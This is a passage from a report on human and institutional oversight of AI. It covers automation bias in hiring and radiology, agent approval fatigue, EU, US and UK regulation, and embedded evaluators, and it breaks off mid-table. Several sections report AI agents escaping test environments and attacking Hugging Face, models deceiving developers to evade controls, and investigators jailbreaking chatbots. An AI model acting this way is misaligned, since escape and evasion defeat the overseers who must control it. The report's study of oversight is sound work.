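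The researchers randomly split the professionals into three groups. The first worked without AI. The second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. They had slightly favoured women when deciding without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

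Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, or blind trust in it. But the biased AI's small influence was enough to change whom they discriminated against.

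An online game with small payments only roughly imitates hiring, and participants questioned whether the AI could rate an interview. Still, the experiment casts doubt on whether the awareness provision in Article 14 will work. The overseers knew which way their adviser was biased, which most real overseers don't, and they did not correct for it.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors in several experiments have made the opposite error and trusted AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

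| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and hospitals would probably not keep one that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. Rarer errors would mislead doctors less often, though doctors who hardly ever see an error may stop looking for one.

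Training in the use of AI does not solve the problem either. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70% did. Some received error-free suggestions, and the others received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious clinical errors. The physicians given the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial was small and used written cases, but its participants had more AI training than most doctors who use a chatbot.

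A trial with real patients is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA that prepares patients' cases before they see a specialist. To check whether doctors simply copied its assessments, the researchers trained software to tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and the software did hardly better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is good evidence that these doctors kept thinking for themselves, but weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake, because the researchers did not plant any.

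Recruiters and doctors both had trouble telling good AI advice from bad, although one group trusted AI too little and the other too much. Warning people about automation bias may not help them tell the difference, because someone who becomes more suspicious of all advice will reject more correct answers along with the wrong ones.

### Losing the skill to take over

Overseers also need to be able to do the work themselves when the system fails, which Gaube and colleagues call handover. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors may lose some of this ability within months. The study covered four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three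 months before it was introduced and the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study does not prove that AI made the doctors worse at finding adenomas. It did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and tired doctors find fewer adenomas. If AI did make the doctors worse, a hospital that counts on them as a backup should give them regular practice without it.

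### Radiologists who were usually right

The best evidence for human oversight comes from radiologists at Northwell Health in New York, who used an AI tool to check scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues compared the tool's output with the radiologists' readings of 32,501 scans and found that they agreed on 98%, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. Specialists in chest imaging then reviewed the disagreements to decide which reading was correct.

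The trade publication DOTmed reports that the radiologists were right in 88.7% of the disagreements. When only the AI flagged a clot, the radiologists were right to reject it 85.6% of the time, and when only the radiologists saw one, they were right 89.8% of the time. Of all the confirmed clots, 15% were ones that the radiologists found and the AI missed. In an earlier version of the study, which Goldberg-Stein presented at a conference in 2024, the radiologists' overall score was lower, at 77%.

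Two percent of the scans is about 650. If the radiologists were right about 577 of these and wrong about 73, the hospitals made roughly 500 fewer errors than they would have by always following the AI. This result deserves more weight than any of the small experiments with invented cases because it involved real patients and practising doctors.

However, the specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so the study doesn't include a count of the mistakes that automation bias would produce, in which the AI is wrong about a scan and the radiologist goes along with it.

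Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in another hospital system through 117,063 scans for the same condition. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year after it arrived, but only 12% by the second year. The researchers say the drop has two possible explanations. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, in which case many of their early rejections were mistakes, or they may have started checking less carefully, in which case many of their later acceptances were mistakes.

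Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which makes a serious decline in care less likely. But death rates are an imprecise measure here, because most patients who have this scan don't have a clot. A hospital could settle the question by having specialists reread a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, without telling them what either had concluded.

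In the same study, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, even after years of using it. Unless they saw very different patients, some of them must often have been wrong. So when a hospital has one radiologist check each scan, how strictly the AI is checked depends on which radiologist does it.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

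Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer reads them all and catches six of the errors, a better rate than most of the radiologists achieved when Dratsch and colleagues misled them. But the reviewer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 990 correct outputs, or about 50.

| | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that nobody corrects | 10 | 4 |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong | 0 | about 50 |
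| Total errors | 10 | about 54 |

The reviewer is right about 95% of the correct outputs and still leaves more than five times as many errors as there were at the start. This happens because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides, then checking reduces the number of errors only if

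p × c > (1 − p) × f.

If the reviewer wrongly overrode fewer than 0.6% of the correct outputs, the six catches would outnumber the new mistakes. The same reviewer would also catch more mistakes than they introduced if the AI were worse, with more than about 77 of the 1,000 outputs wrong. A company that improves its AI and keeps the same reviewers may therefore find that they now introduce more mistakes than they catch.

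Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, it is worthwhile if each error the reviewer catches would have done more than about eight times as much harm as a wrong override. That is quite possible in medicine. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of patients without treatment and fewer than 10% with it, so missing a clot is usually much worse than treating a patient who has none. Similarly, it might be worth wrongly stopping an AI agent a hundred times to prevent one attack on a hospital.

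When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overrides do more good than harm if more than half of them are right. The invented reviewer makes about 56 overrides and is right in six, or 11%. The Northwell radiologists were right in 88.7% of theirs, partly because they overrode the AI in only about 2% of cases, presumably just those where they could see something definite on the scan.

### Approving what an agent wants to do

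With AI agents, the overseer's job shifts from judging answers to approving actions. A coding agent may ask its user for approval before it edits a file or runs a command, sometimes dozens of times an hour. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these requests. The company says people tire of the prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

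People who approve 93% of requests may still be careful. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. To judge how well people catch dangerous requests, we need to know whether those requests are among the 7% they refuse, which the approval rate doesn't show.

Many users stop approving individual steps altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may well be a better use of their attention, but it means they see a harmful action only after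 it has started. An agent can do a lot before someone stops it, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

Programmers have another chance to catch mistakes when a colleague reviews the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

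This is favourable evidence, since doubling the amount of code might have halved the care each change received and raised the failure rate. But if the failure rate stays constant, twice as many changes still produce twice as many failures. If 2% of changes have to be reverted, a team that goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 has 40 failures to deal with instead of 20. Changes are also reverted only after somebody notices a problem, so a security hole that nobody has found yet counts as a success. The study is therefore better evidence about mistakes that break things at once than about those that stay hidden.

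### What makes oversight work better

People oversee AI better when they have fewer cases and more time for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that focused on the answers most worth checking, such as those with borderline grades or of a kind the AI was bad at judging.

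In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the company can identify 100 risky outputs that contain eight of the 10 errors, and the reviewer reads only those. With ten times as long for each output, the reviewer might catch seven of the eight errors and wrongly override only two of the 92 correct outputs. The total would then be five errors, compared with 10 for the AI alone and 54 when the reviewer rushed through all 1,000. This improvement depends on the company choosing 100 outputs that contain most of the errors.

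Splitting a task between a person and AI can also work better than having the person check all of it. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI split the work this way. They also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, although explanations had made no significant difference in their 2024 review. These are correlations across very different experiments, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement.

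Overseers need more than the formal authority to override an AI system. The American judges whom Green describes had full power to override the algorithm and often used that power badly. The recruiters and bankers had the same freedom, but in interviews after the experiment they said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. An overseer in that position needs an employer who wants to hear about errors and accepts the delay when someone stops the system.

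The experienced radiologists showed that skill helps, but overseers can only improve if they find out when they were wrong. The recruiters and bankers complained that they never found out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the results.

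An organisation that wants such data can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many its overseers catch. Airports already do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens that security staff watch. The same test would give a bank or a hospital the number that Article 14 leaves out, and counting wrong overrides too would show whether the overseers were worth having. Green proposes that public agencies produce evidence of this kind before they start using an algorithm. They would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. If they could not show that the oversight works, they could not cite it as a reason to use the algorithm.

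## Can legislatures and regulators keep up with AI?

A bank won't have to prove that its overseers catch mistakes unless a legislature requires it to and a regulator checks the figures. To do this for AI in general, public institutions must be able to make rules in time, get information from inside companies, enforce the rules, and employ enough people who understand the technology. By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules for frontier models, but outsiders still depended mostly on the access companies chose to give them.

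### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on the developers and users of high-risk systems. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later, so legislators added some before they adopted the Act in 2024. Its parts take effect in stages:

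| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices |

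The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, CMS, says they did not because technical standards and official guidance were late and EU countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Most of this delay therefore came after the legislature had finished its work. The provisions on human oversight will now apply at least six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them.

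The EU changed the timetable in eight months, which is quick for an EU law and much faster than it had written the original. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament and national ministers formally adopted it only in June, according to Leaseurope (2026), the leasing industry's association. Until nearly the end, a careful company therefore had to prepare for duties that might not apply.

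AI companies move faster still. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, the company would release about 40 models during the 16 months by which the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone systems. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026) broadly accepts METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025.

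Counting models makes the law look more outdated than it is, because a duty to let an overseer stop a system applies to the fortieth model as well as to the first. Numerical thresholds become outdated faster. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing, a model below that threshold may become as dangerous as the ones legislators had in mind. The Act sensibly lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

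Those extra duties have been binding since August 2025, eleven months before agents attacked Hugging Face. They require developers to assess and reduce the risks of their strongest models and to report serious incidents. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model. The duties probably don't apply to such a model while its developer is still testing it.

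### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU also used the 2026 amendment to ban nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic naked one. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not mention them. Around the turn of the year, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real people, and legislators then added the ban to the amendment. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), about eleven months after the scandal.

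The new AI Act ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Legislators could act this quickly partly because an amendment was already going through Parliament. The harm was also easy to describe, and hardly anyone defended the apps. A rule against loss of AI control has neither advantage, since experts disagree about how likely such a loss is and nobody has a reliable test for it.

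NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law. These sites are public, so anyone can check whether they are breaking the rule. A regulator would find it much harder to tell whether a company had skipped a risk assessment for a model that only its own staff use.

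### Export controls as a licence

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the US government has relied on its existing powers. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws. Both schemes are voluntary. The legal forum Just Security points out that the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement, and that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

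On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models became available again on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that pressure from the administration had led it to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

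The legal basis for the withdrawal was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines the theory that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting technology. A model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to information is not a release of it. The department could instead have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. But a Biden-era rule was to create the category for them, and the Trump administration had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

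Critics say the result is licensing in all but name. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both take this view. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without published thresholds. The government apparently acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The free-market James Madison Institute objects to any regulatory choke point, which it expects any administration to turn into a political tool. The institute would have left testing to the Commerce Department's AI centre, which companies were already giving early access to their models.

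A licensing system requires a company to get permission and penalises one that goes ahead without it. The text of the executive order does neither, but after 12 June a company that released a model against the government's wishes had good reason to expect a penalty, so the critics are largely right about the effect. The main difference is that a licensing law would set out what an applicant has to prove and how it can appeal, and companies and the public have no such text here. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

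The government therefore acted fast enough to keep up with any model. But because it published no criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was containing a danger or punishing a company it was already fighting in court.

US agencies could write ordinary rules instead, but the Supreme Court made that riskier in 2024 when it ended a doctrine called Chevron deference. Under the doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a law that let the Department of Energy set standards for "small electric motors". The department applied it to motors of up to three horsepower, manufacturers sued, and the court upheld the rule because the reading was reasonable. Courts now have to decide for themselves what the best reading of a law is.

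This matters more for AI than for motors, because an agency applying a law from 1938 to AI agents has to interpret its words very broadly. LawAI suggests that Congress pass a new law explicitly giving an agency discretion to define a term such as "frontier model". If Congress did so, judges would ask only whether the agency had stayed within that discretion.

### What the states require

California has gone further than Congress. Legislators introduced its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and protect employees who report dangers. They must also assess catastrophic risks from the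 models they use internally and send the state summaries of the results. The companies write these summaries themselves, but the summaries give California some information about models that are never released.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round its controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer could argue that the country's leading AI safety law did not require the developer to report the attack.

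New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither requires companies to get approval before training or releasing a model. The federal government may also challenge them, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

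### Who can look inside an AI company?

Anybody can test a public chatbot. Kornbluh reports that in 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and a strike on the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain. Outsiders don't have the same access to unreleased models, training records or information about internal incidents.

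Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. But the Commission has no staff stationed inside the companies and has to know what to ask for.

The British government relies on companies' cooperation to test AI models, so a company can choose which of its models the government tests. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the minister Chris Elmore said the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. But in September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

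Embedded assessors are the most ambitious attempt to close this gap. In September 2026, AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that METR staff had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it has no veto over publication. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

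That is an improvement on METR's arrangement earlier in the year, when the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

OpenAI gives its assessors less access. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and is unpaid. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

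Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, though it can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under these terms, an assessor who had studied the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack could have told only the board about it.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

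In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

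Anthropic compares its arrangement to US regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what the AI assessors lack.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Anthropic's consent | A six-week agreement | Federal law |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | A few models and selected tests and records | All the bank's records; they can question its officers under oath |
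| What they can publish | Their results | Results about released models | Almost nothing, because examination reports are confidential |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, in agreed categories | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | The company has no say |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Regulators can stop a practice, fine the bank and remove managers |

The assessors can tell the public far more than bank examiners can. This partly makes up for their lack of power, because bad publicity may persuade a company to change when no one can order it to. But AI companies can dismiss their assessors, which banks cannot do with their examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses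 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to financial auditors.

METR's published work is better than these social ties suggest. It publicly called part of an Anthropic risk report far from adequate, and it later published the finding about faster progress that alarmed legislators. The ties may still affect what METR looks for, and nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

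Legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

Parliaments have found it hard to check the assessors' work. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. White refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December and pointing out that Anthropic could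 share it with a parliamentary committee and still keep it from competitors (Byrne, 2026).

Byrne's argument is strong. Bank regulators routinely read trade secrets, and officials who leak them face legal penalties. Giving legislators or a public agency the right to read the redacted passages would do the company little harm if they kept the contents confidential. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

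### Lawsuits and subpoenas

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. California has better evidence of foreseeability than most plaintiffs, because OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble on the company's own systems before it restarted the tests. OpenAI could argue that the earlier trouble gave it no reason to expect an attack on another company. The state took only four months to bring the case, but a judgment may take years, and several generations of models will have come out by then.

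At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using much older consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Companies cannot lawfully ignore an FTC subpoena, and a court can enforce it, a power the embedded assessors lack.

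The law limits what the FTC can do with the answers. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A company deceives customers if it says its model is safer than it is, but a company that admits the danger may not be deceiving them. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". It is hard to call that warning deceptive. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. This standard fits a dangerous consumer product better than an agent that escapes from a test.

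The inquiry can make a difference even without a penalty. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. But the president can now fire the FTC's commissioners at will, and his administration is in a separate dispute with Anthropic, so the company can plausibly claim that any action against it is political. That claim would be easier to dismiss if Congress had given a more independent agency clear safety rules to enforce.

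The size of the penalties matters too. California's frontier law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since the biggest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and far less for the leading companies. The EU's 7% penalty for a nudification app is at least 35 times as large a share of revenue. If the fine were its only reason to obey California's law, a company would lose money by obeying whenever it expected the resulting delay, even of a month, to cost more than $1 million.

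### The Paris Call

No single country can enforce rules on companies everywhere, and the agreements that governments have reached so far are weak. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

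The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement. Nearly all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so the governments with the most power over them are not part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, which partly makes up for this, and shared alerts could be useful even among a few companies. If an agent finds a way out of one company's test environment, the others need to know within hours. The promise of testing is weaker, because each company can decide when testing is appropriate.

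### Too few experts

All these tasks need skilled people. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the Food and Drug Administration's $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the drug regulator deals with thousands of products and only a handful of companies make frontier models. Even so, $10 million would pay for perhaps 30 or 40 specialists and the computing they need, and the models they study would cost far more than that to train.

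Governments also struggle to hire. Kornbluh says Anthropic's stock market listing left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each, and no civil service can compete with that. People who know the field also move between government and the companies. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards were in place. She also asked which reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

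### When officials use AI themselves

If agencies cannot hire enough people, AI might help their existing staff do more. Officials already use it at several stages of rule-making. The European Central Bank's supervisors use software called Athena to search and sort documents about the banks they oversee. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that the rules needed to be "good enough" rather than perfect.

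The best-documented success is in sorting public comments on proposed rules, which can take officials months. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on a Scottish consultation about licensing cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool sorted more than 2,000 responses into themes, and officials did the same work by hand. The government reported that the results were nearly identical, and estimated that wider use could save 75,000 days of work a year. The government was judging its own product, and one consultation is a modest test, but the trial was well designed because the officials' work provided an independent check.

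In 2024, Alaska's education commissioner used generative AI to draft a policy on mobile phones in schools, and the document that went to the state board cited academic studies that do not exist. The commissioner said she had used AI only for a first draft and had corrected the errors, but some of the invented references remained. Journalists at the Alaska Beacon found them by looking up the citations, which anybody at the department could have done in a few minutes.

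Both agencies gave AI work that people could check, but only the British agency checked it properly. Neither case shows that AI can do what regulators of frontier models find hardest, such as judging whether a company's risk assessment is sound. Both agencies also fell far short of Caputo's conditions for delegating a decision, which include stated reasons that a reviewer can test.

The people agencies regulate also have AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted millions of them with simple software. Today's models could give every fake comment a different style and a plausible argument. An agency might then need AI to read the comments it receives, and a lobbyist could keep revising submissions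 and testing them on a similar system until they had the desired effect.

An agency that uses AI to make up for missing experts faces a harder version of Alaska's problem. Looking up a citation takes no special training, but only someone who could have understood a 300-page safety report without help can notice that a summary left out its one alarming result.

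## How well do AI systems detect faults in other AI?

An agency that has AI read safety reports needs to know how often the AI misses something important. Researchers can measure this by giving an AI overseer work whose faults they know and counting how many it finds. They can also count the faults it reports that aren't there.

The simplest method is to have one AI system grade another's work, but the grader may be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI on the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The human examining committee and language models both marked the written test, and every AI marker gave a higher score than the committee. The AI markers broadly agreed with the committee about style and language but missed most of the legal and logical weaknesses it had found. The study covered only one exam. Its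 main AI marker, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

### Critics that help a human judge

A critic is an AI system that looks for flaws in another system's output and points them out, with reasons, to the person judging it. The idea is that a specific complaint is easier to check than a whole answer. For example, someone who would miss a wrong date in a long article can check the date once a critic has pointed to it.

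In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT, an early critic for computer code. It found flaws better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern wherever AI was better than people to begin with.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way around this problem in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times for each sentence and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of runs that agree with that verdict.

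The researchers then let the AI decide where it was confident and gave the other sentences to people.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
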